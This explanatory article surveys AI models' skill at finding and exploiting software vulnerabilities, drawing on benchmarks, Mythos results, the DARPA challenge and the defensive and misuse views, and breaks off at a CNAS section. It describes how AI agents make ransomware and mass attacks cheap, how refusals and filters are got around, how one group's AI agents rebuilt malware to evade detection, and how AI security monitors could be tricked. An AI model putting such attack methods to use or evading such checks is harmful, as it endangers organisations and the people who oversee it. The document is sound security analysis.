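# AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities: the defensive, misuse and loss-of-control views

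## What vulnerability discovery is and how well AI does it

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software that let someone make it do what its owner did not allow. For decades it was slow work for a fairly small number of specialists, who worked for software makers, governments or criminals, or for the rewards that companies pay for valid reports. In 2025 and 2026 general-purpose AI models became good at it too. Claude Mythos Preview drew the most attention. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme for defenders named Project Glasswing. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this skill makes the world safer or more dangerous, partly because they treat several different abilities as one.

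### One flaw and the words for it

Suppose a company sells booking software to clinics. Patients log in to read their letters, and each letter's web address ends in a number. The software checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the letter belongs to them, so a patient who changes 4017 to 4018 sees a stranger's test results. The missing check is a *vulnerability*. An *exploit* is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as a short script that counts through the numbers and saves every letter.

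The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the company has no fix for it. The fix is called a *patch*. In this example, it might be one line that compares the patient's account with the name on the letter. A patch protects only the clinics that install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Security researchers call a flaw an *N-day* if it already has a public patch, which many users may not have installed.

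*Disclosure* means telling the maker about a vulnerability, and later the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the usual process. The finder reports the flaw and commonly gives the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details are published. The flaw then receives an identifier in a shared international list, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which lets economists like Mosk count vulnerabilities. Two parties can find the same vulnerability independently, which is called *rediscovery*, so the honest finder may not be the first. For example, a thief may have been reading the clinics' letters since January when a researcher reports the problem in March.

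### Five tasks that go by one name

The word "hacking" covers at least five tasks, and a model can be strong at one and weak at the next.

Finding the clinic flaw means noticing that a check is missing in a few hundred thousand lines of code. Proving it means logging in with one test account and opening a letter that belongs to another. Proof matters because much of what looks like a flaw turns out to be harmless, and each false alarm takes up a maintainer's afternoon. Writing the exploit is trivial in this case, but in a modern web browser it can be the hardest part, because browser makers have added layers of protection to stop an attacker from doing more with a bug than crashing the program. Next comes chaining, in which the attacker uses a receptionist's password found in the letters to enter the clinic's network, reach the backups and demand a ransom. Writing a fix is a separate skill,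 because the new line has to shut out strangers and still let the patient's own doctor read the letter.

Nothing crashes when the clinic flaw lets a patient open the wrong letter. Mosk puts missing authorisation checks among the weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm, because confirming them requires understanding how the software is meant to behave. Memory-safety flaws, by contrast, make a program read or write outside the memory it should be using. This either crashes the program or sets off an automatic checker, so a model can make a guess and verify it with almost no effort. By Mosk's count, these flaws made up 17.3% of the CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026, and 36.3% of those in the products of the large firms that first received Mythos Preview. Most documented discoveries by AI systems are memory-safety flaws, as are most of the flaws behind the scores below,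 so those scores may not reflect how well AI finds flaws like the clinic's.

### How an AI agent searches code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method used at Anthropic. It relies on an *agent*, an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as a command line or browser. The researchers gave the agent a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about where it might fail. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adds debugging output where the result is unclear, and tries again. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and the steps that reproduce it. To spread the effort, the researchers had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how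 likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then set separate agents to work on separate files. A final agent read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, shows why reading code helps. Researchers have tested FFmpeg heavily by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in a 2010 rewrite. FFmpeg numbered the slices of a video frame with a counter that could reach numbers too large for the table recording them. This caused trouble only when a single frame had 65,536 slices, and real video uses a handful. Random inputs are very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone who reads the code closely can notice that the sizes of the counter and the table don't match. Carlini and colleagues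 rate the flaw as less than critical and doubt that anyone could easily build a working exploit from it.

Searching for vulnerabilities with AI is cheap by the standards of professional security work. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

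Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because programmers use the same loop of reading code, guessing and running it to find the cause of a crash. A model that can continue this loop for hours without help will find more vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, likewise reports that the model had no specific training on cyber tasks but still got better results on them than its predecessor. If this explanation is right, a developer cannot build a first-rate programming model without also giving it this ability.

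Specialised training can further improve a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find them. In August 2026 the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a harder test of exploit writing.

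### What the tests measured

The most quoted figures come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, which used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

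Those results were soon out of date. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The gains were not limited to one company. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

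The institute notes that its simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, but leaves open whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones. Performance was still rising at the most computing power the institute tried, so the scores understate what a patient, well-funded user would get.

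The most informative test of exploit writing is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. Earlier benchmarks tended to count a crash as success. *ExploitBench* divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line, through causing a crash and gaining limited control of memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each step using random values that a model cannot guess. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, so the test does not measure skill at finding flaws. Within 300 turns, Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models tested, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only when using OpenAI's own command-line tool.

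The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, later ran the benchmark itself. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the results, along with those for 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench, share of steps achieved | CTF-Archive, share of challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
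| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview's score of 57.2 is the share of steps it achieved across all the flaws, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. A model that caused a crash every time and never got further would still collect a fair number of points. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the figures describe what the models can do when nothing blocks their requests, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. The ranking also changes with the task. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, by a margin not much larger than the measurement error. GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, was roughly level with the best Anthropic model of February 2026.

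Anthropic's own comparison of two models that appeared about two months apart shows how abrupt the change was. Carlini and colleagues took flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

### Finding lags behind exploiting as a proven advance

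In May 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, published *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The post drew on the British tests to point out that GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was comparable to Mythos, which Anthropic was holding back, and that a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more guidance from its user.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, resolves much of this dispute by separating finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. According to the review, the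 two had looked equal because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and because several older benchmarks had become too easy for both models to show a difference. The often repeated score of 3 in 10 on the British network simulation seems to come from that weaker version.

For finding, the evidence is murkier. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published, and found the number 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like a leap in skill. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and if many more people search much harder, they will find more with any decent tool. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw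 in a passage someone has already picked out is a good deal easier than locating it in a whole operating system, so this evidence goes only so far.)

The strongest challenge to the enthusiasts comes from curl, a data-transfer library that is one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI infers from this that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. That is probably true, but curl has so few flaws left that it is a poor test of whether one system is better than another.

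Epoch AI concludes that the practical gains in finding vulnerabilities are mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. These gains are important because people still have to check the reports. In Anthropic's review of 198 reports, human contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Companies that worked with the model still wanted experts beside it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes the security startup XBOW, which found the model extremely strong at auditing source code, less so at validating exploits, and at times "too literal and conservative". The Decoder gives a likely reason from the same tests. Many vulnerabilities come from how a system is configured or how its parts are joined, and the model's results suffered more when it lost access to the running system than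 when it lost the source code.

Later models have been uneven in the same way. On a test of complete attack scenarios cited by Epoch AI, Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained "substantially behind Mythos 5 in its ability to exploit them", according to its system card. Mythos 5.1 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests, according to its own system card. The newest model came out on 9 November 2026 under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further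 improvement in finding vulnerabilities.

Far fewer tests measure how well AI writes fixes, the task that defenders need most. Endor Labs, a software security company, asked Fable 5 to repair vulnerabilities in real code without breaking anything. The model passed the functional checks in 59.8% of cases and the security checks in only 19.0%. This is one vendor's benchmark of one combination of model and tool, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that make a model better at exploiting vulnerabilities also make it better at patching them. That may well be true, but they give no patching score to compare with the 181 Firefox exploits.

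### The balance between attack and defence

In security, the *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attacks. A better tool for finding flaws can shift the balance either way, because both sides can use it. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models that find flaws to favour defenders in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which people once feared would help attackers but which now helps to secure much open-source software. They concede that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. A single precedent is weak support for this forecast, and fuzzers, unlike some AI models, did not write exploits.

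The balance between attackers and defenders also concerns only contests between people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and writers on the two subjects can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Three views of AI skill at finding vulnerabilities have formed: the defensive, misuse and loss-of-control views.

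There are three main views on whether AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities reduces or increases risk overall. The defensive view is that the flaws are already in the software, and a tool that finds them cheaply lets the software's owners, including AI laboratories, fix them before attackers exploit them. The misuse view is that the same tool lets criminals and states carry out more attacks with less skill and money, against systems that will stay unpatched for months or years. The loss-of-control view is that this skill gives a *misaligned* AI system, one that pursues something its developers and users did not intend, more ways to get past the limits its operators have set, possibly to the point where they can no longer readily stop or correct it.

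## The defensive view: find the flaws before attackers do

The defensive view starts from the fact that software already contains flaws. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had been there since the late 1990s, and an attacker could have found it in any of those years. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme of that name, software has always had bugs, and many serious ones went unnoticed for years. Searching for flaws changes who knows about them without adding new ones, and people who hold this view want the software's owner to know first.

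### Why owners should gain more than attackers

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published the most confident statement of this view, *The zero-days are numbered*, in April 2026. Firefox 150 had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla explains that attackers have had the advantage until now because a browser contains too much code to defend completely, and an attacker needs only one mistake in it. Browser makers therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford one, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste it.

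Mozilla thinks this is changing because the hardest bugs now take little effort to find. Fuzzing already caught many of the easier ones, but the rest could take an expert months of work. That could be worthwhile for an attacker, who needed only one flaw, but Mozilla would have had to do the same work for every flaw in the browser. A model that finds such flaws with little effort takes away much of the attacker's advantage. Mozilla says it has seen no kind of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

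The 271 fixes show that the model found many flaws, but not that few are left. In a footnote, Mozilla adds the condition that people must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes more and more of a browser, the bugs could become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

Owners have other advantages over attackers. The company that sells the clinics' booking software has the source code, while an outsider has to probe the website. The company can also find and fix flaws in each new version before any clinic runs it. Carlini and colleagues expect this kind of early repair to help put defenders ahead in the long run. Each fix protects every clinic that installs the update. With open-source software such as Firefox or OpenBSD, attackers can read the code too, so the owner's remaining advantages are timing and the power to issue a fix.

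In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. That assumption nearly holds for a browser that updates itself, but not for booking software that a clinic last updated two years ago.

The argument also relies on a prediction that attackers will get the skill whatever defenders do. Anthropic expected it to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a mid-2026 report from a Washington think tank, says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with this skill or will have them in just under a year. If that is right, defenders denied the skill would face attackers who have it. But the argument assumes that building and selling these models for defence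 doesn't speed up their spread to attackers. CSIS is also more cautious than Mozilla about the outcome, expecting AI to strengthen defence only if trusted defenders get access, decide quickly which flaws matter most and have an effective process for repairing them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2014 to 2016, the American military research agency DARPA ran a contest in which fully automated systems attacked and repaired programs made specially for it. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams language models, which the earlier contestants did not have. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the contest from the teams' code and the organisers' records. For about 143 hours, each team's system worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted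 flaws. The organisers modelled most of these flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them afresh so that the AI models could not remember the answers. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The scoring favoured repair, with up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof that a flaw existed.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%) in more than 54 million lines of code. The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. (The often-quoted lower rates of 77% and 61% for the final come from DARPA's initial count of 70 planted flaws.) Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

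The results look less impressive when compared with those of simple tools. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mainly because language models could interpret the code and work out, for example, how to build a valid PDF or spreadsheet that would reach the faulty line. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system was more reliable and kept running after its closest rivals' systems had stopped.

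The defensive view depends on repairing flaws, but patching was the weak point. Zhang and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf coding agent, running a model from early 2025, a working demonstration of each flaw. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of them. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how often a loop could run when the mistake was that the loop never ended. Among the finalist teams, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

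The systems also found 25 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them. DARPA had the finalists open-source their systems and offered $1.4 million in prizes for using them in critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues doubt that small projects can easily adopt them, because the teams built them for large cloud budgets and a volunteer maintainer may have only one computer. Better general models have since made much of this engineering less necessary for finding flaws. One finalist's system coordinated 53 components, while Carlini and colleagues found flaws with only a plain coding agent.

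### Big Sleep and Chrome

In an early real-world success, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, found a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). Researchers from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gave the agent recent changes to the code and asked whether similar mistakes remained elsewhere. This is easier than an open-ended search because the agent starts with an example of what might be wrong. Big Sleep found a function that mishandled a special value of −1 and could therefore write outside its own memory. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before the flaw had appeared in an official release.

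Users of official releases didn't have to install anything, and attackers never had a chance to use the flaw against them. The team wrote that in such cases "there's no scope for attackers to compete". They then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They still called their results highly experimental, and thought a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably be at least as effective.

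In July 2025, Google reported that its intelligence analysts had signs that attackers were about to use an SQLite flaw known only to the attackers (Walker, 2025, *A summer of security*). Big Sleep found the flaw, and Google was able to stop the attack before it happened. This supports the defensive view more directly than the 2024 case does, because attackers already knew of the flaw and lost the chance to use it. The account comes from a Google executive, gives few details, and credits both the agent and the intelligence.

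By 2026, this work had become routine for Google's browser, Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that check new code every day. In May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one. Google also had AI search the existing code, and it found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker read a user's files. Models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities. A second agent criticises the drafts, others write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Together, Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined.

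Those numbers resolve some of the doubts about patching that remained after the DARPA competition, at least for a company with Google's engineers and budget. But they are counts of fixes and don't measure how many attacks those fixes prevented. Google calls finding and fixing a bug "only half the battle", since the fix still has to reach users before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

### Training AI to attack in order to defend

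Mozilla and Google put general-purpose models to defensive use. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from February, goes further and argues that defenders should deliberately train AI agents to attack. Its argument starts with the economics of attacks. A sophisticated attack used to take so much expert labour that criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude tools against thousands. An AI agent can tailor its attack to each of those thousands at almost no extra cost, so its user can profit even if most attempts fail. The attacker in this argument is a technically able criminal who wants money and has no state backing.

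Zhuo and colleagues don't think the usual safeguards will stop such a person. Removing dangerous material from training data doesn't stop a model from reasoning about code. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has a copy of the model can retrain it cheaply to stop refusing. Filters on its answers can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. Restricting access no longer helps once a comparable model is free to download. Defenders therefore need to learn in advance how AI-driven attacks will unfold, and they can't tell from a list of vulnerabilities which ones an attacker would use or how.

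The paper proposes better tests that cover a whole attack. It also proposes training agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. These suit machine learning because an exploit either works or fails, which gives the agent a clear signal. The strongest agents would never leave closely audited ranges. Developers would use records of these agents' attacks to build and release separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

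Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections. One is that training AI agents to hack at an expert level may be too hard, because good data on real attacks is scarce and agents use specialist security tools poorly. They accept the difficulty and call for more joint research. This objection is now much weaker. The best CyberGym score given in their paper is 28.9%, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August. Another objection is that criminals may avoid AI agents because they are unreliable and easy to detect. They reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, but spread because they were profitable. A third objection is that AI progress might stall. They answer that existing models already strain defences and that it would be risky to plan on a stall. There has been no sign of a stall in the ten months since.

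They have more trouble explaining how to keep a successful attack agent in responsible hands. They suggest strict access controls and concede that this remains a significant challenge. But a few pages earlier they argued that access controls fail because models leak and other people rebuild them. The plan also depends on developers being able to build an agent that is good at repair and poor at attack. If both skills come from the same improvements, as Carlini and colleagues believe, the "defensive-only" agents would need guarding as well.

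### Protecting AI laboratories

An agent trained to attack would be worth stealing, as would any leading AI model. A thief would want its *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models, and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain their developers. Theft of Mythos Preview would also have undermined its restricted release, which was meant to give defenders a head start. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that theft would harm the developer, which may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and its country, which could lose years of technological advantage to a rival.

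In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because its developer could usually run it more cheaply. Good open-weight models also make stolen ones less valuable. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, since a country that had fallen behind could use it to catch up. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, so the concern rests on what attackers could do and what they would gain.

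Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND devised a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups or disloyal employees, and level 5 against a state that makes attacking the laboratory a top priority. Their report distinguishes 38 ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3.

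A laboratory is in some ways an ideal user of AI that finds flaws. It has its newest model before anyone else, it can search the software that stores and runs the weights, and it can install fixes on its own machines without waiting for customers. But fixing software won't stop an employee with legitimate access from copying a file. Securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Research ideas are much harder to contain than weights, according to a second report by RAND, because they are in documents, messages and people's heads.

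Anthropic has published its security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. As of October 2026, it aimed to complete most of a long list of improvements against theft and tampering by July 2027. It had also built prototypes to find out how much extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, would slow its work. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

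### Security without finding bugs

Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely, argues in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* that AI could help secure laboratories in ways unrelated to finding vulnerabilities. Many good security practices are too laborious for people to follow, but a laboratory could adopt them if AI labour becomes abundant. The post concentrates on insiders, partly because most outside attackers begin by impersonating one.

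It suggests four changes. An AI could read every command an employee types, flag the suspicious ones and block the worst before they run. It could also take over some sensitive work, so that an administrator describes a task in plain English and no longer has the access needed to do damage. AI could write the detailed permissions that give each person and program only what they need. Tools for this have existed for years, but hardly anyone outside the military uses the strictest ones because they are so tedious to set up. Finally, AI could investigate far more security alerts than a human team has time for.

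Parts of this are already in use or planned. Walker says Google has used an AI-based system to detect insider threats since 2018, and that the system processes billions of events a day. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI checking them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

The argument assumes that the AI is *trusted*, meaning that it isn't trying to undermine the security measures. Redwood Research sets aside the case where it is, though it suggests that trusted models could watch untrusted ones the way they watch people. Someone might also trick the monitoring AI into approving a harmful command. The post's best answer is that a spy can't practise safely inside the laboratory, so a trick that takes many attempts is little use if the company catches and fires the spy after the first. Even so, the author is "very unsure"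 whether the measures together would radically reduce security risk, and leaves open whether the models available at the time were good enough.

If the argument is right, it supports using capable AI for security more than making AI good at finding vulnerabilities. A model could review commands and write permissions well while being mediocre at finding flaws in a browser. But laboratories may not be able to develop the first ability without the second, since skill at finding vulnerabilities seems to come with general coding ability.

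## The misuse view: the skill helps criminals and states

So far, defenders have had the best results at companies such as Google and Mozilla, which employ many security engineers and make browsers that update themselves. Most organisations that depend on software have neither advantage. A clinic, for example, might run booking software written by another company, alongside a payment terminal, a phone system and a few old computers that staff are afraid to change. People who hold the misuse view think AI skill at finding flaws increases risk because criminals and states can use it against organisations like this clinic.

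### One open flaw is enough

The clinic has to secure all those systems, while an intruder needs a way into only one. According to the US National Academies' expert consultation, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), this imbalance has historically favoured attackers. It also limits what partial repair can achieve. Suppose the clinic's systems have 50 exploitable flaws and AI helps the suppliers fix 45 of them. Finding a way in now takes longer, but an intruder with the resources to keep searching will still find one of the other five.

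Most criminals can't afford to keep searching. This is the central argument of *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, an older economic analysis published by Microsoft. It describes criminals who have limited gains and real costs and must make a profit on average, so many technically possible attacks are not worth carrying out. If this is right, the clinic has been fairly safe despite its flaws, because robbing it would have cost more than it brought in.

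### Cheap attacks and ordinary victims

Close to two billion people used the internet when *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* appeared, and many of them neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. The paper explains this with the same choice between crude mass attacks and tailored ones that Zhuo and colleagues describe. Tailoring takes work for each victim, so it pays only against victims who are worth much more than average.

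Suppose an attack tailored to one clinic costs a criminal $20,000, mostly to pay a skilled hacker. It succeeds 5% of the time and brings in $100,000 when it does. The average return is $5,000, which is $15,000 less than the attack costs, so the criminal leaves the clinic alone. Now suppose an AI agent does the work for $200 but succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The average return falls to $500, which is still $300 more than the attack costs. Attacking a thousand clinics this way would cost $200,000 and bring in about $500,000.

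The agent in this example is ten times worse than the human expert, but it still makes an unprofitable attack profitable. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost. The payoff must exceed $400,000 for the human expert but only $40,000 for the agent, an amount many more organisations could pay. A model that fails 199 times out of 200 would also look harmless on most benchmarks.

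Some costs won't fall as far, because somebody may still have to negotiate the ransom and launder the money. But the criminal pays for that work only after an attack succeeds, so it reduces the payoff without adding to the cost of trying.

Real estimates suggest that $200 may be too high for parts of the work. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model composes and directs a ransomware attack. One full run used about $0.70 worth of GPT-5, and the paper argues that a small open-weight model could bring this close to zero. Average ransom payments exceeded $2 million by 2025, as gangs concentrated on prominent victims, and the paper predicts that automation will make smaller victims profitable. The $0.70 covers only the use of the model in one run, not failed attempts or anything that happens after the ransom note.

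Cheap AI labour also changes which software is worth searching for flaws. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) contrast a human attacker, who looks for one difficult bug in a product with millions of users, with a model that can find thousands of easy bugs in products with thousands of users each. The clinics' booking software, a product of the second kind, was too small to interest a skilled attacker and may never have had a skilled defender. In May 2025 the researchers judged some of these attacks still too expensive to carry out widely, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

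### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because attackers' work is easier to compress into fewer steps and less time. One agent can look for a flaw, write the exploit and compose a convincing phishing email without asking anyone's permission. Defenders have to monitor systems, check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a patch that crashes a clinic's server stops the clinic's work for the day, while a criminal whose exploit crashes it can try another clinic.

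The experts in the consultation compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Security often came second because it was hard to measure, while new capabilities were easy to demonstrate. Safer programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came only gradually, after major incidents. The experts conclude that security can lag behind new capabilities for long periods, and that catching up takes incentives from regulation, markets and professional norms. They consider the stakes higher now because the United States depends far more on digital infrastructure and AI is advancing faster than the early internet did. They think restricting access to the strongest models may gain some time but probably won't stay effective for long.

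The National Academies are more hopeful about the longer term. Organisations could move from occasional security checks to a continuous defence, in which AI systems look for flaws, patch them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents, all using one constantly updated picture of the organisation's network. It would also include *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Defenders can see inside their own systems far better than outsiders can, so attackers would struggle to copy this advantage. The National Academies say the outcome depends on sustained investment and coordination, and that the challenge of the next several years is to speed up the transition.

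Both forecasts are expert judgements. The consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations, and according to it, there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. The long-term forecast also applies better to a bank than to a clinic, which may not have a list of the machines it owns.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) had already made the same two predictions in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They reviewed research and reported incidents and found that AI had influenced attack more than defence, and that defenders had made little use of it for sorting and repairing flaws. They also found that most AI-driven attacks on software had taken place only in research settings, while attacks on people, such as phishing, were already common. The finding about software is now out of date because of how attackers have since used AI.

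Buying more defensive AI may also bring less protection than the buyer expects. In the economic model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use their own AI to adapt to whatever defences they meet, so each dollar spent on defensive AI buys less protection. Attackers adapted before AI too, but AI makes adapting much cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that adapted this way. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and when one did, they rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

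In the model, defenders can stop attackers from gaining by having more places to attack if they fully combine the warning signs from all their systems, so that an attempt on one helps to protect the others. This is close to the shared picture of the network that the National Academies have in mind, and it is just as hard for a small organisation to build.

### Three reasons from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, because it has let them watch more systems than people could and respond in real time. CNAS gives three reasons why this could change.

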